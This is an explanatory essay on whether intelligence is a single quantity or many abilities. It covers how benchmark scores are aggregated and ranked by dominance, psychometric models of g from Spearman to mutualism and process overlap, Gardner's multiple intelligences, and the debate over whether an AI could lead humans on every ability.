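# Is intelligence one quantity or many, and what would follow if an AI led on all of them?

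## What it means for intelligence to have one dimension or many

People call someone intelligent if they reason, learn and solve problems well. They usually speak of intelligence as an amount that one person can have more of than another, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw it as a single line that rises over the years. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether one quantity lies behind most mental performance or the word covers many abilities that can rise and fall separately.

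Much writing about AI assumes without argument that intelligence has one dimension. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses the term "linear model" for the assumption that all intelligent beings fit, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. This assumption is about ranking and doesn't specify how fast anything moves along the scale. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence still rely on it, because a growth curve needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

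Debates about the linear model tend to confuse the question of how many numbers it takes to describe an intelligence with the question of what a system would do in the world if it were ahead of people on all of them. Even if a single number described intelligence perfectly, nobody would yet know whether doubling it would double the rate of medical discoveries or barely change it. And if the description took fifty numbers, a system could still be ahead of people on all fifty.

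### Profiles and totals

Researchers compare AI systems mostly by means of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A system's level on each of several abilities, written as a row of numbers, is its ability profile. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, divides general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and reports that the AI models of the time had very uneven profiles, strong on knowledge and weak on storing new long-term memories. It then turns each profile into one score: 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, where 100% would match a well-educated adult. (OpenAI has released stronger models since.)

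An aggregation rule is a formula that turns a row into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each level by a weight for how much that ability counts and then adds the results. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, does roughly this. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the company combines selected benchmarks with prescribed weights.

How much a total score leaves out depends on the correlation between the tests, which measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It runs from 1 (whoever ranks higher on one test ranks higher on the other) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the rankings are opposite). In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) computed the correlations between the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard, using scores from 4,576 language models. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, correlate at 0.96,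 so a model's rank on one closely predicts its rank on the other. A test of following instructions and a different reasoning test correlate at only 0.32.

Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on how well a total can preserve two scores. If the scores correlate at ρ, no positively weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. The limit is 0.99 when ρ = 0.96, so the total can preserve almost all of both scores, but it falls to 0.71 when the scores are uncorrelated.

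An invented example with four abilities shows what happens to rankings. The labels are only there to make the numbers easier to follow.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Memory | Planning | Total, equal weights | Total, mathematics counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 21 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 34 | 44 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 23 to 21. If mathematics counts twice, A beats B by 30 to 27. A is five points ahead in mathematics, while B is five ahead in writing and two in planning, so A wins whenever mathematics counts for more than 1.4 times as much as each of the other abilities. Someone hiring an actuary and someone hiring a speechwriter would sensibly choose different weights, and neither would have grounds to say that A or B is simply more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that whatever score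 one model of general intelligence produces, another, about equally plausible model will produce a very different one.

C, by contrast, leads on all four abilities, ahead of A by 1, 6, 2 and 4 points and ahead of B by 6, 1, 2 and 2. Any weighted sum of these leads is positive as long as the weights are positive, so C ranks first whichever ability is given the most weight. C is said to dominate A and B, which means it is at least as good on every listed ability and better on at least one. C also ranks at least level with A and B under any other rule in which a higher level on an ability never lowers the result, such as multiplying the levels or taking only the lowest.

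Ranking profiles by their total gives a complete ordering, in which any two profiles are either ranked or tied, while ranking them by dominance gives a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs unranked. By dominance, C ranks above both A and B, but A and B can't be ranked against each other until somebody supplies weights.

### Which rankings survive a change of weights

Economists met the same problem in indices of national well-being. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that profile x ranks at least as high as profile y under every possible set of weights if and only if x is at least as high as y on every component. If x is at least as high on every component, no set of weights can make its weighted sum lower than y's. Conversely, if x ranks at least as high under every set of weights, it does so when all the weight is on any single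 component, so it must be at least as high on each one.

The theorem matters for test scores because their scales are partly a matter of convention. A test designer could square the mathematics scores in the table without changing who is better at mathematics. A would then have 81 points for mathematics, B 16 and C 100, and the equal-weight totals would be 93, 35 and 124. A would now beat B, even with the same weights. C would still beat both, because dominance depends only on who is ahead on each ability, and rescaling each ability's scores separately doesn't change that as long as it preserves their order.

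Comparisons that fall short of dominance can still differ in strength, and Foster and colleagues measure that strength. They keep part of the original weighting and reassign the rest in whatever way most favors the lower-ranked one of the pair. The robustness of a ranking is the largest share of the weighting that can be reassigned without reversing it. Starting from equal weights, the ranking of B over A has a robustness of one eleventh, or about 9%. The ranking of C over either of them has a robustness of 100%.

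They then applied the measure to the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2004, in its older form, which weighted health, education and standard of living equally. Across 177 countries, 69.7% of all pairs were fully robust, meaning that one country was at least as good as the other on all three components. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs were. Norway came first, but every other country in the top ten except the Netherlands beat it on at least one component. The size of the gap in overall score is also a poor guide to whether a ranking is robust. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount, but Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, whereas Canada was ahead of Ireland on health.

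Weights, then, matter least when the two sides are far apart overall and most when they are close, and AI leaderboards follow this pattern. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for their six benchmarks and found that the top model changed in 38% of the draws, with 23 different models reaching first place. The winner under equal weights was 441st in mathematics. Few people would defend the more extreme random weights, and when Sha and Zhao kept the weights close to equal, the winner changed in only 12% of draws. The effect is milder in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which ranks language models on how far their register shifts with the prompt. The same four models stay on top under every composite rule tried, but the order of the top three depends on the weights.

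How often one profile dominates another also depends on how the abilities correlate. If four abilities were unrelated, one of two people picked at random would dominate the other in one case out of eight. With ten abilities, it would happen in one case out of 512. Positive correlation makes dominance more common, and Foster, McGillivray and Seth's *Composite Indices* connects the share of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation. For two abilities without ties, the share of pairs in which one side dominates is (1 + τ)/2. But positive correlation doesn't guarantee that the same model comes first under every weighting. In Sha and Zhao's full set of models, all fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, and the winner still changes with the weights.

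Dominance also has a weakness, because it depends on which abilities are listed. Adding an ability to the list can end a system's lead, but it can't give the lead to a system that is already behind on another ability. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study the limiting case, where the list contains every environment a computer could simulate. They analyze a mathematical definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which defines intelligence as the reward an agent collects across all such environments, with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. The length of a program depends on the choice of reference computer. Leike and Hutter show that this choice can bring the score of any computable way of behaving arbitrarily close to the maximum, and can bring the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent built to be optimal,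 arbitrarily close to the minimum. They therefore call the measure "entirely subjective".

Dominance also fails when the list of tasks is unlimited. Leike and Hutter prove that no way of behaving dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any fixed behaviour somebody can write an environment that rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. A claim that an AI is "better than people at everything" therefore needs a finite list, and people have to choose it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes its list from research on human cognition and presents it as a practical framework, warning that some human processes may not matter for machines and that machines probably have processes that humans lack. Having to choose a list limits what dominance can establish, though not by much in practice, because people who disagree about weights may well agree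 that mathematics, writing, memory and planning belong on the list.

### Where the dispute came from

The idea of a machine ahead on every ability is older than the argument about dimensions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would be far ahead of everybody on every ability. If A and B were the only two people in the world, it would have to beat the best level that either reaches on each ability, which is (9, 8, 5, 6), a profile that neither of them has. C exceeds all four levels, though not by the wide margin Good had in mind. Good also argued that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

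The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes a superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows exceptions, and "of interest" leaves open which domains count. An exception makes the ranking depend on the weights again, but only a little. If C's planning score fell from 8 to 3, below both A's and B's, C would still have 29 points under equal weights. B would overtake C only if planning counted more than three times as much as each other ability, and A only if it counted more than nine times as much. This assumes that abilities add up. If one weak ability can spoil a whole task, even a few exceptions could matter a great deal.

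In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his site, The Technium. He argued that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He treated the number of dimensions in machine intelligence as an open question but rejected Kelly's conclusion, because one entity can be superior on every dimension, however many there are.

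Felten is right about the logic, as the case of C shows. But Kelly also claimed that no single entity will ever do everything better than people do, which amounts to predicting that nothing like C will exist. Logic cannot settle that prediction, but evidence about actual systems is relevant to it.

Even if C existed, its dominance would show only that it ranks above A, not how much more it would achieve. C has 34 points to A's 21, but it might achieve slightly more than A or a thousand times as much, depending on how abilities combine into results (by adding, multiplying or in some other way) and on what else the results require.

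These arguments have produced four positions. Defenders of a general factor hold that scores on different mental tests correlate so strongly that one number fairly summarises most of what the tests measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Kelly, hold that there are many abilities and that any way of combining them into a total is arbitrary. Those who follow Good and Felten think the number of dimensions doesn't matter, because a system that leads on all of them is ahead without any need for a total. Good would add that its lead includes designing its successors. Sceptics about impact hold that even such a system would change the world less than we would expect from its scores, because progress also requires experiments and data that thinking alone cannot supply.

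Some of these positions are compatible. Kelly argues both that no total is fair and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Someone could accept everything Chilson and Schwitzgebel write about totals and still expect, as Good did, that a machine ahead on every ability would leave people far behind.

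## The case that human intelligence has one general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, along with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. All fifteen correlations between the six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 for music and pitch discrimination to 0.83 for classics and French. Similar content doesn't explain the pattern, because music and pitch discrimination seem closely related, yet pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with classics, at 0.66.

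Psychologists call this all-positive pattern the positive manifold. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) reject Spearman's explanation of the pattern but accept it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, found in hundreds of studies. They also reject the suspicion that test designers create it by discarding tests that don't correlate with the rest. Designers of working-memory tests, in which people hold some information in mind while processing other information, never required positive correlations but still found them.

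### How one factor produces the correlations

Spearman concluded that a single quantity, which he labeled g for "general", enters into every mental performance. In the simplest version of his model, a test score is a weighted sum of g and a part s that only that test draws on:

score = λ × g + √(1 − λ²) × s

When scores, g and s are all measured in standard deviations, the weight λ equals the correlation between the test and g, which psychologists call the test's loading. The specific parts of different tests are unrelated, so two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

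If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on g, the correlations between them are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in test scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. Real sets of tests give similar results, and Kovacs and Conway cite two standard estimates of 40% and 50%. The remaining differences come from abilities that only some of the tests share, skills specific to one test and measurement error.

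An analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations alone. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the first loading. With three tests, this is weak evidence for a general factor, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Spearman's data were a harder test, since six loadings had to reproduce fifteen correlations. The loadings usually given for his table run from 0.96 for classics to 0.65 for music, and the product of any two is within 0.06 of the correlation between those subjects.

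The share of variance also depends on the method. In the three-test example, g accounts for 50% of the variance, but the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, would account for 66% because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60% as the typical share for the first component in human test data.

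### The hierarchy of abilities

Larger sets of tests soon showed that some tests have more in common than g. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation or spatial navigation. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed a list of separate abilities to explain this, but those abilities turned out to correlate with each other too.

Most researchers now use a hierarchy that includes both a general factor, called g, and more specific abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of decades of test data that placed many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones in the middle and g at the top. Researchers later combined his scheme with one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, on which *A Definition of AGI* bases its ten domains. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving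 unfamiliar problems), crystallized knowledge (using what one has learned), visual-spatial ability, speed and retrieval from memory. In this model g explains why the broad abilities correlate with one another, and it affects scores on individual tests only through those abilities.

Fluid reasoning correlates so strongly with the general factor, g, that the two may be statistically the same factor. Kovacs and Conway describe a review of fourteen studies in which the correlation between fluid reasoning and g was at least 0.93 and sometimes perfect. Most of those studies were too small to detect a modest difference between the two.

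The best evidence that different collections of tests measure the same g comes from giving several collections to the same people. Wendy Johnson and colleagues did this in 2004, and Krakauer reports that the g factors from the different collections correlated above 0.95. But in a later study by the same group, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 for a collection made up entirely of matrix puzzles, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. The choice of tests therefore makes little difference as long as they are varied enough.

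This result partly answers the complaint that any total depends on arbitrary weights. Two psychologists who independently choose broad sets of tests will rank people in nearly the same order on g, though they can still disagree about two people who are close together. Their actual totals will also agree less well than 0.95 suggests, because that figure is for the underlying factors, after correcting for measurement error.

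### The same correlations with no general cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the positive manifold could arise without any general ability. He imagined that the mind contains many small, independent elements, that people differ at random on each, and that every test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples share some elements.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally important elements, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If one test uses 640 elements and another uses 490, they will share 0.64 × 490 = 313.6 on average. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 640 × 490, which is 560, so it is 313.6/560 = 0.56. In general, if two tests use shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). The third test in the table uses 360 elements.

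| Pair of tests | One general factor | Thomson's random samples |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 313.6 / 560 = 0.56 |
| First and third | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 230.4 / 480 = 0.48 |
| Second and third | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 176.4 / 420 = 0.42 |

Adding more tests wouldn't help distinguish the two models. A fourth test with a loading of 0.5 on g has the same expected correlations with the others as one that uses 250 of the elements. In Thomson's model, a person's total over all 1,000 elements behaves like g and correlates with the three tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. But the total is only a sum that two people can reach with different elements, and no single thing in either of them produces it. Kovacs and Conway cite a 2009 mathematical demonstration that no statistical method can distinguish the general-factor model from the sampling model.

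*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarizes three objections to Thomson's model raised by Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although under the model a narrow test should use few elements. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while the similar tasks of repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others, whereas damage to a common pool should weaken them all.

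In a later article, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) question whether the facts behind these objections are robust. The point about brain damage is also a problem for g. Kovacs and Conway argue that if people solved verbal and spatial problems with a single general ability, an injury to that ability should impair both, but some injuries impair only one. Such selective damage counts against any theory in which all tests depend on one undivided resource, whether a general ability or a pool of interchangeable elements.

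### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006: mental abilities can support one another as they develop. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The researchers compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water might also tend to have more fish and more plant species, but an ecologist wouldn't look for a general lake factor, because these things can support one another.

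In the model, each ability grows along an S-shaped curve toward a limit set by its own resources, and gets a boost from the other abilities as it grows. In the main simulation there are sixteen abilities and the strength of each boost is 0.05. Setting growth to zero in the model's equation gives the level at which an ability settles:

final level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the other fifteen levels)

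The limits vary from person to person around an average of 3, and a high limit on one ability doesn't predict a person's limits on the others. The boosts raise the level at which the abilities settle from about 3 to about 12, and the correlation between abilities from zero to about 0.5. Solving the sixteen equations together shows why. Each final level equals the ability's own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all sixteen limits, all divided by 1.05. The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so someone with a high sum tends to do well on everything.

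A factor analysis of 1,000 simulated people found one dominant factor, although the model contains no general cause. Van der Maas and colleagues still found a dominant factor when they varied the boosts between abilities at random and let some be negative. When they made the boosts stronger within four groups of abilities than between the groups, the simulation produced a hierarchy with g at the top.

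Mutualism also fits the finding that test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at eighteen, while scores in later childhood predict them well. In the model, early performance depends on starting levels and growth rates, which do not affect the level an ability finally reaches.

Another objection to the theory comes from Gilles Gignac, who argued that g is already stable at the age of three, when mutual help should have had little time to create correlations. Van der Maas and Kan published a rebuttal. The 2006 article itself acknowledges a harder problem with heredity. Tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable, and the model reproduces this only if the genetic influences on different abilities correlate slightly, which brings back a little of the common cause that the theory was designed to avoid.

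### Processes that hold back many tests

Process overlap theory, which Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe as a modern sampling theory, keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but drops the random sampling. Kovacs and Conway propose that nearly all tests require executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Verbal and spatial tests also require processes specific to their kind. Tests of different kinds correlate because they share executive processes, and tests of the same kind correlate more strongly because they share the specific processes too.

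In this theory, strengths within one domain add up, so a good vocabulary can compensate for weaker grammar, but the chances of success in different domains multiply. If someone has a 50% chance of coping with the executive demands of a test question, a 90% chance of coping with spatial demands and a 60% chance of coping with verbal ones, they will solve 45% of spatial questions and 30% of verbal ones, a gap of 15 points. With a 95% chance on the executive part, they would solve 85.5% and 57%, a gap of 28.5 points, so weak executive processes hide differences between a person's other abilities.

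John Duncan's experiments on goal neglect illustrate the bottleneck. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and had to switch streams when a sign appeared. Some failed to switch even though they could repeat the instruction correctly before and after the task. Almost everyone more than one standard deviation below average in fluid intelligence failed in this way, while people above average very rarely did.

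Kovacs and Conway regard g as the result of this overlap. Some defenders of g see their theory as an ally, as in the 2016 reply *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*. A g theorist could welcome a small set of processes that limits performance on nearly every test. The two sides still disagree about whether those processes form a unit. As evidence that they don't, Kovacs and Conway cite the often weak correlations between scores on different tests of executive function.

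Jensen's version of g avoids some of the criticism because he treated it as a property of the brain, such as the speed of mental operations, that affects every ability at once, rather than as an ability that people use. His view is consistent with specific brain damage, since an injury can destroy one ability without changing the speed of the others. But nobody has found a property that explains enough of the differences in g between people. Kovacs and Conway call the integrity of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, a promising candidate, yet it accounts for only about 10% of those differences.

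### A summary or a cause

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues use two kinds of measurement to illustrate the question of whether the general factor, g, causes test scores or only summarizes them. When several thermometers rise together, the temperature has caused all the readings. When an economic index rises, it summarizes what companies have done without causing it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the thermometer view of g as the most common one among psychologists. Kovacs and Conway (2019) instead treat IQ as an index of specific abilities.

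There is excellent evidence that g summarizes the correlations between test scores, but much weaker evidence that it causes them. At least three other mechanisms produce the same correlations, and a century of research hasn't identified the cause, though that doesn't rule one out. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms may operate together.

A forecaster who wants to replace a row of scores with one number needs only the summary. So does one who wants to guess how a person will do on a new test, provided that the person comes from the population in which psychologists measured the correlations. Forecasting what happens when something changes is harder, because the models that agree about the correlations disagree about that:

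- If g is a cause, raising it by one standard deviation raises scores on the three tests in the example by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. Improving a skill that only one test uses does nothing for the others.
- In Thomson's model, a change that improved every element used by the first test would, on average, also improve 64% of the elements used by any other test.
- In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit on one ability by one point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. Added together, the others gain more than the ability that changed.

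A forecaster who expects progress to raise all abilities together therefore needs a causal explanation. It could be Spearman's or mutualism, since gains would spread across abilities under either.

The history of human test scores shows why correlations between people aren't enough to establish that intelligence is one quantity. Average scores rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, but only 2 to 3 points in half a century on tests such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Vocabulary tests and Raven's matrices have similar loadings on g, the general factor, at around 0.8. If g itself had risen, scores on both should have gone up by similar amounts.

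Some g theorists accept that the gains in test scores over time had little to do with g, although that conclusion is controversial. If they are right, g could still describe how people differ at one time, but it would not be what rose. Plotting intelligence as a line over time requires evidence about change over time, which the positive manifold (the positive correlations among different tests) doesn't provide.

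### Whether g fades at high ability

Spearman himself reported in 1927 that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel rediscovered the effect in 1989. In their data, the average correlation between the parts of an IQ test fell from about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 to about 0.4 among those above 122. At 0.7, one score accounts for 49% of the variance in another, and at 0.4 it accounts for only 16%. If scores follow a bell curve, one person outscores the other on both of two tests in about 75% of randomly chosen pairs when the correlation is 0.7, and in about 63% when it is 0.4.

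The size of the effect is in dispute. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that researchers had not replicated it consistently, and they listed several flaws in the methods, including the ceiling effect. When a test is too easy for able people, most of them score near the maximum, which alone lowers the correlations. A later meta-analysis by Blum and Holling found that the average correlation fell by about 0.15 for each 30-point rise in IQ. At that rate, tests would still correlate positively among the most able people anyone has studied, but one number would describe those people's abilities less well than it describes everyone else's.

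Process overlap theory offers a reason why test scores correlate less among people with higher ability. In this theory, executive failures are common among people with low scores and affect nearly every test, which makes their scores on different tests correlate. Among people who rarely have these failures, differences in verbal, spatial and other specific abilities matter more. If the theory is correct, a forecaster can't assume that the human g scale extends beyond the best human scores, because the executive failures that produce much of the correlation would no longer limit performance there.

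## The case that intelligence is many abilities with no fair total

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, suspected that Spearman's general factor came from how Spearman analyzed his data. In 1938 Thurstone reported results from 240 students on 56 tests. He explained their scores with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualization, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

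He could do this because one table of correlations allows more than one explanation. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.64, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.32. One analyst might propose a general factor on which all four tests load 0.69, plus a second factor on which the verbal tests load 0.4 and the spatial tests −0.4. Another might propose a verbal ability and a spatial ability that correlate at 0.5, with each test loading 0.8 on its own ability and zero on the other. Both explanations reproduce all the correlations. Thurstone preferred the second kind, in which each test depends on as few abilities as possible, and called this "simple structure".

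In 1938 Thurstone also required the abilities to be uncorrelated. That rule fails in the example, because two uncorrelated abilities would give the verbal and spatial tests a correlation of zero, not the actual 0.32. Thurstone met the same problem when he and Thelma Thurstone tested schoolchildren for a study published in 1941. They could get a simple structure only by letting the abilities correlate, and factor-analyzing those correlations produced a higher-order general factor. Thurstone accepted this factor because his own method had led to it, and he allowed that it might be Spearman's g. He still thought a profile of abilities was more informative than a total.

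### Gardner's eight intelligences and Sternberg's three

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, started from a different kind of evidence. For his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* he surveyed research on brain damage, child prodigies, evolution and other cultures, and asked which human capacities stand apart from the rest. Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter they wrote with Gardner, list his eight criteria for a separate intelligence:

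- Some people, such as prodigies, savants or stroke patients, have it at a level far above or below their other capacities.
- It has its own basis in the brain.
- It develops along its own path.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- People can express its content in symbols, such as words or musical notation.
- Mental tests support it.
- Laboratory tasks can separate it from other intelligences.
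- It has identifiable core operations for processing information.

Gardner recognizes eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skilled use of the body), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (telling apart plants, animals and other natural things). He added the last one in the 1990s. He has turned down many other candidates, including attention, because it isn't tied to any particular content, and humor, because he can explain it as a mixture of logical and interpersonal intelligence.

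The criteria leave room for judgment. The philosopher John White objected that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen other criteria and found other intelligences, and Davis and colleagues concede "a certain degree of subjectivity". Other psychologists who believe in many abilities have reached very different counts, and J. P. Guilford eventually proposed 150 abilities.

Robert Sternberg proposed three kinds of intelligence in 1985. Analytic intelligence is for evaluating and comparing, creative intelligence for coping with novelty, and practical intelligence for handling everyday situations. He argued that conventional tests mainly measure analytic intelligence. Sternberg designed a test that scores each kind separately, but Nathan Brody re-analyzed its results in 2003 and concluded that the scores were substantially related to one another and to general intelligence.

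### Tests of Gardner's theory

If the intelligences are largely independent, as Gardner claims, a person's high score on one should do little to predict their score on another. Beth Visser tested this in her thesis, *Beyond g*, and published an article under the same title with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006. She gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. She included nonverbal tests for most of the intelligences so that skill with language would not decide the results.

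Scores on the different tests tended to correlate positively and showed a large general factor. All the tests of purely cognitive abilities correlated significantly with a separate measure of general ability. Davis and colleagues report that these were the linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests. The two tests with the highest loadings on the general factor were a mathematical reasoning test and a classification task from the naturalist domain, which Gardner had added as a separate intelligence.

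The musical and bodily-kinesthetic tests, and one of the intrapersonal tests, did not correlate significantly with general ability. With 200 people, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.14 to be significant, so general ability accounted for less than about 2% of the differences in those scores in this sample. The result for movement agrees with Gardner, but the evidence on music is mixed because Spearman's schoolchildren who did well in music also tended to do well in classics and French.

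The size of the general factor therefore depends partly on which abilities are tested. A total from reasoning, language and spatial tests summarizes people fairly well, but it becomes less informative as tests of music and movement are added. Critics of Gardner often reply that music and movement are talents, not forms of intelligence. That may be a sensible use of the word, but it excludes by definition some of the abilities that fit a single total worst.

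Gardner published a reply to Visser, Ashton and Vernon, who answered it in the same issue of the journal *Intelligence*. Davis and colleagues attribute the result to the use of standard psychometric tests. They want researchers to observe each intelligence in several natural settings, using materials that don't depend on verbal or logical skill. Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, call such assessments "intelligence-fair" and give the example of judging interpersonal intelligence from how people interact. The objection is reasonable for interpersonal intelligence, which a written test may measure badly. It is less convincing for Visser's naturalist and spatial tests, which were closer to what Gardner describes.

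Gardner and his colleagues did develop assessments of this kind for young children, in Project Spectrum. In one study of 15 first-graders at risk of failing at school, 13 showed an identifiable strength in at least one of the areas assessed, which ranged from mechanical science to movement. This is useful for a teacher but weak evidence for independent intelligences. Most children given eight chances to show a strength will show at least one, even when the abilities are moderately correlated. A better test would give natural assessments to a large sample and report how the scores correlate. Gardner has not pursued one, and in a passage quoted in *“Neuromyths” and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*, he acknowledges that he has "not devoted significant effort to creating such tests".

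Davis and colleagues also propose testing whether skills within one intelligence correlate more strongly with each other than with skills in other intelligences. But believers in g predict the same thing. In the example with four tests, the verbal tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and at only 0.32 with the spatial tests, yet there is still a general factor. Gardner and Moran suggest that correlations between intelligences could show how the intelligences interact. This is possible, since the mutualism model produces a positive manifold from abilities that merely help each other grow. This explanation would save the claim that the abilities are distinct, but not the claim that strength in one is a poor guide to strength in another.

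Brain studies don't settle the question either. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences and reports distinct patterns of activity that fit them. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (2023) rejects the idea of independent, brain-based intelligences. Even if each intelligence had its own network, people with one good network could tend to have other good ones, just as people with long arms tend to have long legs.

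Davis and colleagues say that Gardner has never denied that g exists or that it is useful for some purposes, which makes the dispute narrower than it looks. Perry Klein argues in *Multiplying the Problems of Intelligence by Eight* that a weak version of this kind of theory is uninteresting and a strong version lacks support. Every believer in g already accepts the weak claim that no two people have exactly the same profile. The strong claim is that the intelligences are independent, which Visser's results contradict for most of the cognitive ones.

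### No ladder of minds

Critics of a single scale have a stronger argument about minds in general than about people. People are one species, with similar brains and often similar schooling, so a total that works for them might not work for other kinds of minds.

In his WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) compares the single scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below mammals and mammals below humans. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree on which every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly thinks intelligence branches in the same way, and he challenges the reader to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but its mind is far more limited than ours in many other ways.

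Kelly goes too far when he writes that no single metric exists for animals. In *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species using counts of published reports of behaviors such as tool use, innovation and deception. A single factor accounted for most of the variation between species. But primates are close relatives, and nobody has a comparable result for a group that includes octopuses and parrots. There is less reason to expect abilities to correlate across more distantly related minds.

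Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to AI. They call a mind familiar or strange depending on how much it thinks and acts like us. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and they regard AI as the strangest intelligence people have encountered, because it has neither our evolutionary history nor our bodily needs. They expect it to perform some tasks at a superhuman level but also to make mistakes that few people would.

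A machine's score on a test designed for people may therefore mean something different from a person's score. IQ tests are useful because people who are good at the puzzles tend to be good at many other things, but a machine can be good at the puzzles without having the other skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that failures, too, may mean something different in a machine. Engineers can change a photograph in ways that people don't notice but that make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Critics sometimes treat such a mistake as proof that the program has no real intelligence, although nobody concludes that people are unintelligent because they fall for optical illusions.

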